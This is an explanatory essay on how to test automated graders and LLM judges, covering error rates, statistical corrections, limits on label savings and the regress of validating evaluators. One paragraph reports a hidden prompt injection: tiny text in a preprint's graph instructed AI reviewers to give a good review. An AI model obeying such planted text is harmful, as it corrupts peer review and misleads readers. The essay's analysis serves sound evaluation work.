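Researchers call the testing of a grader meta-evaluation. It usually goes as follows.

1. Draw a sample of answers from the models that the grader will assess.
2. Have competent people label each answer right or wrong without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Run the grader on the same answers.
4. Count how many right answers it accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects.

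An automated grader's sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose people label 925 answers in a sample of 1,000 as right and 75 as wrong.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 925 right answers | 888 | 37 |
| 75 wrong answers | 56 | 19 |

The grader agrees with people on 907 of the 1,000 answers, or about 91%. It accepts 96% of the answers that people marked correct (its sensitivity) but rejects only 25% of those they marked wrong (its specificity). A program that accepted every answer would agree with people 92.5% of the time, because people marked only 75 answers wrong.

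This shows up in chance-corrected statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement two graders would reach by chance if each kept its overall acceptance rate. Here chance agreement would be about 88%, so kappa is only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and the program that accepts everything gets zero.

A random sample of a good model's answers also gives little information about the grader's specificity, because few of them are wrong. The grader rejected 19 of 75 wrong answers, so a 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 17% to 36%. This uncertainty hardly matters for models that are nearly always right, but it matters a great deal for weak ones.

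### Judges that agree too readily

The error rates in this example resemble those that *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports for real judges. In that study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, and had to analyse the mistakes before giving a verdict.

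Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found that 86.5% to 95.4% of each model's comments were valid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, which Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so the judges' overall accuracy still looked high. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge.

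A panel of judges can miss the same errors as a single judge. All 14 judges, from five companies, accepted the same 26% of the invalid comments, even after the researchers had repaired many badly formatted verdicts. A simple majority vote had a specificity of 19.2%. A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges object, raised specificity to 30.9% with a sensitivity of 95.5%. Using the veto, the estimate of how often a model's comments were valid was off by at most 2.8 percentage points.

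That small error depends on the models being good. If a model were right only 60% of the time, a panel with those two rates would score it at about 85%. Finding the best number of objections, four, also required human labels. A regression that estimated each judge's error rates from five labelled sets of comments did better, with a maximum error of 1.2 points on the remaining set. Without any labels, its error was 15.8 points.

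The study covers one task, and its judges are now more than a year old. The worked example accompanying the judges' prompt also shows a valid comment, which may have made them more lenient. Other judges err toward strictness. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of the 94 others (96.8%). Deciding whether two points match is probably easier than finding the flaw in a comment about code, so comparing the two studies' rates doesn't show how much judges have improved.

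### What the error rates do to a score

If θ is the share of a model's answers that are really right, the share that the grader accepts is, on average,

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts right answers that the grader accepts, and the second counts wrong answers that slip through. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, and a model that is right 60% of the time, this gives

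0.96 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.876

The model scores 87.6% and passes the 80% mark, although correct grading would put it 20 points below that mark. The table compares this judge with one that has GPT-5.4's error rates from the reviewing study.

| True rate | Score from the lenient judge | Score from the stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 3.2% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 36.8% |
| 60% | 87.6% | 53.5% |
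| 80% | 91.8% | 70.3% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 87.1% |

Under the lenient judge, a model that is always right scores only 21 points higher than one that is always wrong. With a pass mark of 80%, any model that is right more than about 24% of the time passes. A real 10-point improvement raises the score by only 2.1 points, which a reader could easily mistake for noise. Under the stricter judge, a model has to be right more than 91% of the time to score 80%.

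### Correcting the score

Rearranging the equation gives a correction that statisticians credit to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two lines:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the model that scored 87.6%, this is (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21, or 60%.

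The correction can also show that the error rates came from the wrong judge. In the bookkeeping test, the LLM judge accepted 10 of the 20 written answers. With the lenient judge's error rates, the formula gives a true rate of minus 119%. The lenient judge would accept about 15 of 20 answers even if all were wrong, so the bookkeeping judge almost certainly has different error rates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, and for the lenient judge the denominator is 0.21. If the judge's specificity is 0.20, a score of 87.6% corresponds to a true rate of 47.5%. If it is 0.30, the true rate is 67.7%. An error of five percentage points in the specificity can therefore change the estimated true rate by more than twelve.

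Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Before small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate on n test answers, q₁ is the judge's sensitivity and q₀ is its specificity. People have labelled m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers to estimate q₁ and q₀. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. Suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the lenient judge then grades an unlimited number. The 95% interval still extends about 20 points on each side of the corrected 60%. If people had instead labelled 200 of the model's answers and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 7 points.

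A better judge reverses this comparison. Lee and colleagues show that with many labels and equal sensitivity and specificity, their method can beat human labels alone only if both rates are above about 85%. At 90%, it does better for models whose true rate is between 17% and 83%. They checked seven judges against these requirements, treating human votes from Chatbot Arena as the truth. None beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did beat them.

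Even an accurate correction for the failures an automated judge misses doesn't help when the judge reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of deployed agents that caught roughly a fifth of failure patterns. If such a judge raises no false alarms and reports failures in 2% of conversations, dividing by 0.2 gives a corrected failure rate of 10%. But in one batch the judge reported no failures, so the corrected rate would also be zero. People would have had to read the conversations to find out how many failures there were.

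### When the judge treats models differently

The correction also assumes that the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on every model. Lee and colleagues justify this on the grounds that evaluators use the same judge and prompt throughout. Unlike some rival methods, theirs still works when the share of right answers changes, but it can't correct for a model whose wrong answers are more convincing than usual.

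Suppose an evaluator measures the lenient judge's error rates on an old model and then uses the judge to grade two new ones. The first new model is right 70% of the time, and the judge makes errors at the same rates as before, so the corrected score is 70%. The second is right 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are so plausible that the judge rejects only 10% of them. Its observed score is 93.6%, which the formula corrects to 88.6%. The worse model therefore ranks first, with a corrected score well above a pass mark of 80%.

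*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets the judge's error rates vary between groups of answers. This helps if the evaluator knows where the judge makes more errors. With an unfamiliar model, it is safest to have people label some of that model's answers, but it is then unclear how many labels the judge saves.

### Why a judge saves at most half of the labels

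For new models, the case that matters most is a judge that is no more accurate than the model it assesses. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, presented at ICLR in 2025, that such a judge can save at most half of the human labels, however many answers it grades.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of human-labelled answers to measure the judge's bias on the model in question. Suppose the judge accepts 87.6% of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers, which people also grade, the judge accepts 88% and people accept 61%. The judge's acceptance rate is 27 points too high on the labelled answers, so the estimate for the model is 87.6 − 27 = 60.6%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative, so at its best setting it never does worse than the human labels alone.

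How much it helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the variance that remains is a fraction 1 − ρ² of what it was, so the share of labels saved is ρ². Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same information. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half when

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ model's true rate

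where agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is correct.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the judge grading them is no more accurate than the model. At most half of the answers the judge flags as wrong will actually be wrong, because the judge must misjudge at least 10 of the 100. If it flags 6 of the wrong answers, it misses 4, so it must also flag at least 6 good answers to reach 10 mistakes. If it flags all 10 wrong answers, it must also flag at least 10 good ones.

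The squared correlation is the product of two differences:

ρ² = (share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged) × (share of flagged answers that are wrong − share of unflagged answers that are wrong)

The first difference can't exceed 1, and the second can't exceed one half because at most half of the flagged answers are wrong. The product is therefore at most one half. The lower limit of 0.5 on agreement rules out a judge so often wrong that reversing its verdicts would make it a good one.

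The result also assumes that each answer is scored as right or wrong, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the method is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box. The most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as doing the task, because otherwise a model could be a far better judge than performer. A program that checks proofs, for example, may be reliable even though it couldn't have found any of them. The limit loosens as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades can save up to three-quarters of the labels. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helps somewhat, but for the prediction-powered method the limit of one half still holds under a similar condition.

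In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the saving stayed below half in almost every case. The clearest exceptions came when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are all old now, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are current.

A judge can also meet the easier condition and still save few labels. The lenient judge agrees with people on 67.6% of the answers from the model that is right 60% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply and a larger saving is possible in principle. But ρ² is about 0.10, so the judge saves only about a tenth of the labels. With GPT-5.4's error rates from the reviewing study and a model that is right half the time, the saving would be 71%.

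### Questions the judge can't answer

Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge less accurate than the models can reverse their ranking. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the judge's own answers serve as the key. The judge is right on 80. Both models are right on the same 80, and model A is right on 5 more while model B is right on 15 more. On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, a correct answer counts as a mistake and a wrong answer counts as correct. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

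They found a milder version of this on MMLU, where grading with the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate, badly scrambled the order of the top ten models. The pattern of the judge's mistakes matters, since a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but erred at random, preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

Evaluators can often make the judge's task easier by giving it a reference answer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) notes that judges without one struggle to give an objective score and are easily influenced by context. A reference reduces the task to checking whether two answers match, so the authority for the verdict comes mostly from whoever wrote the reference. This doesn't help with questions nobody has answered yet. Being able to do a task also doesn't make a model good at judging it. Jain and colleagues single out Gemini 2.5 Pro as an excellent writer of feedback,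 yet it accepted nearly half of the invalid comments.

### Relatives and specialists

Dorner and colleagues cite two studies (Liu et al., 2023; Panickssery et al., 2024) in which LLM judges rated their own output more favourably than that of others. Caban considers judges' preference for models of their own family large enough to distort rankings, and recommends using judges from at least two companies.

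Using a judge from another company is sensible, but that judge may still share the tested model's misconceptions. All 14 of Jain and colleagues' judges wrongly accepted some of the same comments, which suggests that some mistakes are common to the whole field.

Evidence on whether judges agree with specialists is mixed. Dorner and colleagues report that the judges in the original MT-Bench study agreed with experts about 85% of the time, but they also cite later studies that found poor correlations with expert ratings. They calculate that 85% agreement alone would guarantee the correct order only for models more than 30 points apart, because all of the judge's errors could favour one model and count against the other. *EuroExec* tried one frontier model as a judge and immediately reproduced biases described in earlier studies, though it calls for more work with other judges. In *ClinConsensus*,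 GPT-5.1 was stricter than the physicians.

Caban cites figures from a study by Gurram in which every grader's verdicts could be compared with those of two people.

| Grader | Kappa against human labels |
|---|---|
| Search for expected words | 0.049 |
| Panel of three language models | 0.432 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.567 |
| One person against the other | 0.835 |

The word search was hardly better than chance. The single judge beat the panel, so adding judges doesn't necessarily help. The judge and the panel both fell well short of the agreement between the two people.

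Sometimes specialists share no standard for a grader to match. Caban also cites a study by Jafari and colleagues in which three certified psychiatrists rated models' answers about mental health. They scored −0.203 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, so they agreed less than they would have by chance. An automated grader that matched one of them perfectly would still disagree with the other two. The designers of such a test need to decide what a good answer is before they look for a grader.

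### Judges that may decline to answer

*Trust or Escalate* describes an LLM judge that compares two answers and abstains if its confidence score is below a threshold, much as a human examiner who is unsure about a script can pass it to a colleague. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method guarantees that level of agreement for the verdicts that remain.

The threshold comes from comparisons that people have already made. The procedure starts with a very high threshold, counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases that clear it, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true rate of disagreement. It then lowers the threshold step by step, stopping before the bound exceeds the permitted 10%. If the judge agreed with people on all of its 22 most confident cases, that would be enough to show with 90% confidence that the true rate of agreement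 on such cases is at least 90%. The method does not depend on how the judge works, but it assumes that the comparisons made by people are a fair sample of future cases.

Such a guarantee is useful only if the judge doesn't abstain on nearly everything, so the confidence score has to be informative. Asking the judge for its confidence works badly because judges are overconfident. The researchers instead show the judge a few choices made by one human annotator and have it use them as examples when deciding. They repeat this with other annotators' choices, usually simulating five annotators in all. Confidence is high when the simulated annotators agree. On AlpacaEval, this method cut GPT-4 Turbo's average calibration error from about 0.22 to 0.10.

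To save money, the method starts with a small judge and passes a case to a larger one only when the small one's confidence is low. The table shows results for comparisons of summaries, with Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo as the judges.

| Target agreement | Measured agreement | Share of comparisons judged |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
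| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |

The method met the 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo without the option to abstain never met it.

This is a real advance for an evaluator with a million comparisons to make, because at the 90% target people would have to decide only 443,000 of them. It doesn't contradict the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, because the evaluator saves labels by tolerating some wrong verdicts, whereas their theorem concerns unbiased estimates of a model's score. The wrong verdicts could all favour one model. If 10% of the verdicts on the 55.7% of cases that the judge decides are wrong in the same direction, the overall score moves by more than five points. Dorner and colleagues add that abstaining can also bias the results if the judge abstains more often on some models than on others.

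The guarantee also covers agreement with the majority of human annotators, who may be wrong. It would be much weaker if applied to verdicts of right and wrong instead of comparisons. Among Jain and colleagues' comments, 92.5% were valid, so a judge that accepted every comment would meet a guarantee of 90% agreement without catching any errors. An evaluator issuing a certificate would want separate guarantees for right and wrong answers.

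### The unassessed judgement layer

Caban argues that for widely used agent benchmarks, nobody has properly measured the grader at all. He divides the evaluation of an agent into three layers. The first is how well the tasks represent the intended ability, the second is how closely simulated users or environments resemble real ones, and the third is judgement. He gives each layer a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that

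V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the layers keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, 42% survives. Caban presents this calculation as a heuristic. It assumes the layers fail independently, and the three quantities aren't measured in the same way, so the product is best read as a reminder that faults accumulate.

Caban then tries to estimate the values for four benchmarks, one of them with two groups of users. For τ-bench with speakers of standard American English, he estimates 0.62 for the tasks and 0.88 for the simulated users. He gives no value for judgement on any of the four, and refuses to guess one. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, uses an LLM judge for some of its tasks, but he found no published comparison of that judge with people. The other three, τ-bench, SWE-bench and OSWorld (which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks), use fixed rules. He measures judgement by agreement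 between raters, and with a fixed rule there is no second rater to compare. He concludes that readers can't convert a score of 82% on one of these benchmarks into a claim about 82% of the intended capability.

Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluation suggests that the gap is common. Twenty-six of them report no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. He and three language models coded the papers independently, and they agreed well on this question, with an alpha of 0.834. His broader claim, that about 80% of the papers omit, misuse or incompletely report such a measure, is less secure. Agreement on it was only 0.549, and individual coders' figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. He also chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so neither the 26 of 55 nor the 80% describes the field as a whole. Five of the 55 papers contain no ratings whose reliability they could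 have reported.

As the argument holds, a grader's consistency is no evidence of its correctness, but "not applicable" is a misleading entry for unit tests. An evaluator can have people assess the same pieces of code and then calculate the tests' sensitivity and specificity, just as for an LLM judge. METR's maintainers did something close to this for SWE-bench Verified. In Caban's own procedure, such a comparison comes before the calculation of the bound. Evaluators can therefore measure the judgement layer of these benchmarks with ordinary methods, if someone pays for the human labels.

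## The regress of authority in automated evaluation

Human labels can show how accurate an LLM judge is only if the labels are correct. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had previously merged, so a careful reader may want someone to check the maintainers too, but that person's verdicts would raise the same doubt.

Amram, Farchi and colleagues (2025) ask in *LaajMeter* who evaluates the evaluator, and warn that giving the job to another language model only moves the problem up a level. The worry applies to human graders too.

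1. A grade can support a certificate only if people know that the grader is reliable.
2. People can learn that a grader is reliable only by comparing its verdicts with another grader's.
3. No grader can establish its own reliability.

If every grader must be validated by another grader, an issuer who tries to justify a grade can keep adding graders for ever, let two graders validate each other, or stop at a grader that nobody has validated. Ancient Greek sceptics made the same argument about knowledge in general. The argument would rule out driving licences as well as AI benchmarks, which is a reason to suspect it demands too much.

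The claim that no grader can establish its own reliability is the hardest to dispute. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) recount in *Who Validates the Validators?* that researchers at MIT posted a paper claiming GPT-4 could ace the university's exam in electrical engineering and computer science. Critics debunked it within hours, partly because GPT-4 had graded its own answers. However, a grader's own verdicts can show that it is unreliable. If an LLM judge prefers whichever of two answers comes first, swapping them will expose the fault without a second grader.

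### Does anyone have to know that the grader is reliable?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. A child who sees a cup on the table knows it is there without knowing any optics. Similarly, an LLM judge that grades 99% of answers correctly does so whether or not anybody has tested it.

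An untested automated judge may grade accurately, but anyone who issues a certificate based on its grades needs a reason to trust them that outsiders can examine. Suppose ten firms each use an untested judge, and only one of the judges is good. The firm with the good judge has accurate grades, but its staff have no better grounds for trusting them than the staff of the other nine firms have for trusting theirs.

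Goldman's view is more helpful further along the chain. The issuer needs evidence about the LLM judge because there are specific reasons to doubt such judges, including that many of them accept a high share of wrong answers. She doesn't need evidence that the accountant who labelled the answers can add, unless someone has a reason to think he can't. The chain can reasonably stop at a grader whom nobody has good grounds to doubt, as long as anyone who finds such grounds can reopen the question.

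### The experimenters' regress

Physicists have faced a similar problem with their instruments. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins, who describes the dispute in *Changing Order* (1985), points out that a good detector is one that registers the waves if they are there, but nobody knew whether waves as strong as Weber reported existed. Physicists needed to know which detectors were good to determine the right result, but they needed the right result to judge the detectors. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He argued that the dispute ended partly through negotiation about whose work to trust, not through experiments alone.

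The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the physicists had ordinary evidence against Weber. For example, Weber had reported matching signals from his own detector and another group's, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the recordings were four hours apart. That mistake counted against him whether or not gravitational waves existed.

Collins also describes a laser that caused no regress, because its builders could tell whether it worked by seeing whether its beam vaporized concrete. A regress develops only when the disputed result is the only evidence that the instrument works.

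In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that its response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Someone has to examine the mathematics to find out whether the result is wrong, and therefore whether GPT-5.6 Sol judged it correctly.

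### How physicists validated thermometers

The makers of early thermometers had no accurate thermometer to compare them with. If T is the temperature and h is the height of the mercury, a maker needs to know the function f in

T = f(h)

but to measure f, he needs readings of T from some other source. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang explains how physicists escaped from this position.

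People first judged temperature by touch. Crude instruments that showed only whether one thing was warmer than another mostly agreed with touch, which gave people a reason to trust them. But the instruments turned out to be more consistent. If a person takes one hand out of hot water and the other out of cold, then puts both into a lukewarm bath, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the instrument gives a single reading. People therefore came to trust the instrument over touch when the two disagreed, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with touch.

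In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Regnault could make this comparison without knowing the true temperature. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, in which each stage begins with an imperfect standard and corrects it.

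This method is better than having graders validate one another in a circle, because the instruments could fail the tests, as mercury thermometers did. Evaluators can work in the same way. They start with human labels, build a judge that mostly agrees with them, examine the disagreements, and correct whichever side is wrong. The audits that found mistakes in benchmark answer keys used much the same process.

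Graders are harder to improve this way than thermometers were. Regnault's test would not have caught a type of thermometer that was consistently wrong, but temperature appears in so many physical laws that a bad scale would have led to errors elsewhere. Few laws connect a grader's verdict on an essay to anything else. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so they may share errors that mercury and air thermometers would not, since mercury and air expand for different physical reasons.

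Candidates have an interest in their own scores, so an examiner has to expect some of them to try to influence the grader. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that Nick Brown, who investigates scientific papers, found a hidden instruction in a graph in a preprint. Tiny text, in the same colour as the graph, told any AI reviewer to produce "a balanced but ultimately good review". The publisher retracted the published paper. Such attempts can make a grader that was accurate last year unreliable this year.

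### Judges of judges

Some researchers use language models to check LLM judges. A meta-judge receives the question, the answer and the first judge's verdict and reasons, then rates that verdict. It may also receive several verdicts and either pick the best or write its own. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work, much of which comes from four research teams.

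Yuran Li's team had several meta-judges score each verdict and discarded the verdicts that scored below a threshold. On JudgeBench, a labelled test for judges, this improved the precision of the remaining verdicts by more than 15% but left the discarded ones unresolved. The experiment used only 350 verdicts.

Another team, led by Wu, had a single model write answers, judge them and judge its own judgements, then trained it on the results. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, but another language model picks the winners on that benchmark, so the result is less independent than it looks. Training also brought the model's judgements closer to people's, though these gains shrank in later rounds. The model still gave too many high scores and improved little at judging answers it hadn't written.

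The survey also covers work by Ma and colleagues, who added an unbiased judge to a panel. This had little effect unless the meta-judge could already identify the unbiased judge and give it more weight.

Silva and colleagues see meta-judging as promising but conclude that stacking models has limited value, because the models share biases and the extra layer mostly checks consistency rather than truth. Suppose each judge accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and an answer counts as good only if every judge accepts it. If the judges' mistakes are independent, extra judges soon remove most of the wrong answers. But if 26% of wrong answers fool every judge, as 26% of the invalid comments did in the study by Jain and colleagues, and mistakes on the rest are independent, the share of wrong answers accepted can't fall below 26%, however many judges are added.

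| Judges | Wrong answers accepted, independent mistakes | Wrong answers accepted, 26% fool every judge | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 96% |
| 2 | 56% | 58% | 92% |
| 5 | 24% | 35% | 82% |
| 10 | 6% | 27% | 66% |

When judges share errors, a panel of ten rejects a third of the right answers and still accepts more than a quarter of the wrong ones. Adding more judges cannot bring the share of wrong answers accepted below 26%.

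*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a paper in algebra, reports that several independent AI reviews missed gaps in two of its arguments. GPT-5.6 Sol found the gaps when the author asked it to rewrite the paper in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The paper concludes that informal agreement among AI systems "is not a certificate of correctness". The change of method helped, not a change in the kind of reviewer, since GPT-5.6 Sol is a language model too.

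Disagreement between judges can still be useful as a warning. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, proposes having a panel of small models check whether an AI system's answers comply with regulations, and sending a case to a person when the models' scores differ by more than a set amount. On 49 annotated cases, the models agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions could lower a judge's agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert leaves it to later work to test whether disagreement is a useful signal. Even if it is, no person will see the cases in which all the judges make the same mistake.

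### Testing judges on invented data

LaajMeter is an attempt to end this regress with a simulation. Amram and colleagues at IBM wanted to test an LLM judge of code translated from an old programming language, a field with few experts. Without experts, engineers can still check a judge by giving it work from a better and a worse model, but they may not know which statistic to use or what result is good enough. LaajMeter is meant to answer those questions.

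The simulation has 100 test items and a model with a "true" score between 0 and 30 on each one. It also has 40 variants of the model, whose average scores are above or below the model's in steps of half a point. Ten judges see the true scores with errors added. The best judge makes large errors on 8 items and the worst on 80.

A t-test can check whether a judge gives the better model significantly higher scores. Even the worst judge passed once the models were two points apart, so this check can't separate good judges from bad ones. Another check uses Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare how a judge ranks the items for one model with how it ranks them for the other. For the closest pair of models, tau ranged from 0.79 for the best judge to 0.48 for the worst, and Amram and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.70. But when the models were five points apart, even the best judge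 reached only 0.68. An engineer who applied the threshold strictly, without knowing how far apart the models were, might reject every judge.

More fundamentally, this check compares the judge only with itself. A judge that ignored the answers and gave higher marks to longer questions would rank the items identically for both models and get a perfect tau of 1. None of the imaginary judges does this, because their scores are the true scores with errors added. The true scores are also invented, and Amram and colleagues took the distribution of those scores from their own LLM judge.

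LaajMeter can therefore keep an engineer from using a statistic that wouldn't detect even a very noisy judge. It can't show that a real judge is measuring the quality of the code. Amram and colleagues still describe comparison with human experts as the gold standard.

### People who change their criteria while grading

That gold standard also changes. Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automated graders. It suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, some in code and some as prompts for an LLM judge. The user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners tried it on a language model that picked out named entities, such as companies, from tweets.

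In a study by Shankar and colleagues, participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided, after seeing more outputs, that it was enough if most were. One participant said he had marked some outputs bad only to stay consistent with his earlier marks.

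Participants could also mean different things by the same criterion. All nine wanted no hashtags in the results. One participant didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the symbol, so the grader was right for only one of them. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, the nine gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

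Some of this drift is an improvement. An accountant marking explanations may notice by the twelfth answer that models often explain the wrong ledger, and she is right to add a rule about it and re-mark the first eleven. The change from "all" to "most" is more troubling, because the participants seem to have lowered the standard to fit what the model produced. A useful test of a revision is whether the reason for it would still hold if a different model had written the answers.

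Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, since participants changed them in response to the outputs and a new model will produce new outputs. A study of nine people doing one task can't establish that, but evaluators should plan for it. They can revise the criteria on a pilot set, re-mark everything under the final version, and measure the LLM judge only on fresh answers. Their estimate of the judge's accuracy is then based on one known standard, though a later model may still make mistakes that the standard doesn't cover.

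People shouldn't always be the final judge, either. Several participants trusted an automated check more than themselves on some criteria, such as word counts.

### When there aren't enough experts

The 722 manuscripts are an example of a model producing more work than the available experts can read. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, most of which took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A single referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need nearly 14 years to review them all.

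Experts must also be able to follow the work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant, and one had a formal check in Lean. Lee writes that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have binned it if he had received it as a journal editor.

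Expert opinion can also change after a first reading. In February 2026 OpenAI tried its model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that OpenAI first thought one of these attempts was likely to be correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts and others.

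A reader also needs to know about the model's failures. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. If the model really solved 350 problems and wrote convincing but false proofs for only 2% of the other 3,650, it would claim 423 solutions, of which 73, or 17%, would be false. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That would help experts estimate how many false proofs to expect, though it wouldn't identify them.

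### Planted errors, running code and real outcomes

Some tests of a grader don't need a second grader's opinion to label the answers, because the evaluator introduces the errors herself. For example, she can take 200 correct bookkeeping explanations, change a figure in each to make it wrong, and count how many of the errors an LLM judge catches.

Gravitational-wave researchers adopted the same method. In 2010, a few members of the LIGO project secretly added a false signal to its data. The other researchers found it and prepared a paper about it before learning it was false.

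Collins's objection to calibrating a detector applies here too. A planted signal shows that an instrument responds to signals of that kind, but real signals may differ. Suppose the judge catches 95% of the altered figures but only 20% of conceptual mistakes, which nobody thought to plant. If 30% of the real errors are conceptual and the rest are wrong figures, the judge catches 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 73%, of all real errors.

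Published mistakes that have since been corrected make a more realistic test. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a kit that checks proofs in statistics papers using language-model agents and Lean. In three cases with published corrections, the kit found every known error and raised no false alarms. In one, it recorded that a lemma's proof relied on a condition the lemma doesn't assume, which the published correction also notes. That case is a weaker test than the others because the researchers knew about the correction when they chose which results to check. Three cases are too few to give an error rate, and published corrections contain only mistakes that somebody noticed.

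Running a program gives a result instead of an opinion about whether it works. But it doesn't show what the program does on untested inputs, or whether the expected result was the one the user needed, which is where many of the faults in SWE-bench came from.

Real outcomes are the closest thing to Collins's block of concrete. If a supplier complains that an invoice is wrong, the firm learns of the problem without a grader. But suppliers complain more readily about being underpaid than overpaid, and a mistake in a tax return may stay hidden until an inspection years later. When a test is meant to help prevent a rare disaster, waiting for the outcome defeats its purpose.

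### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

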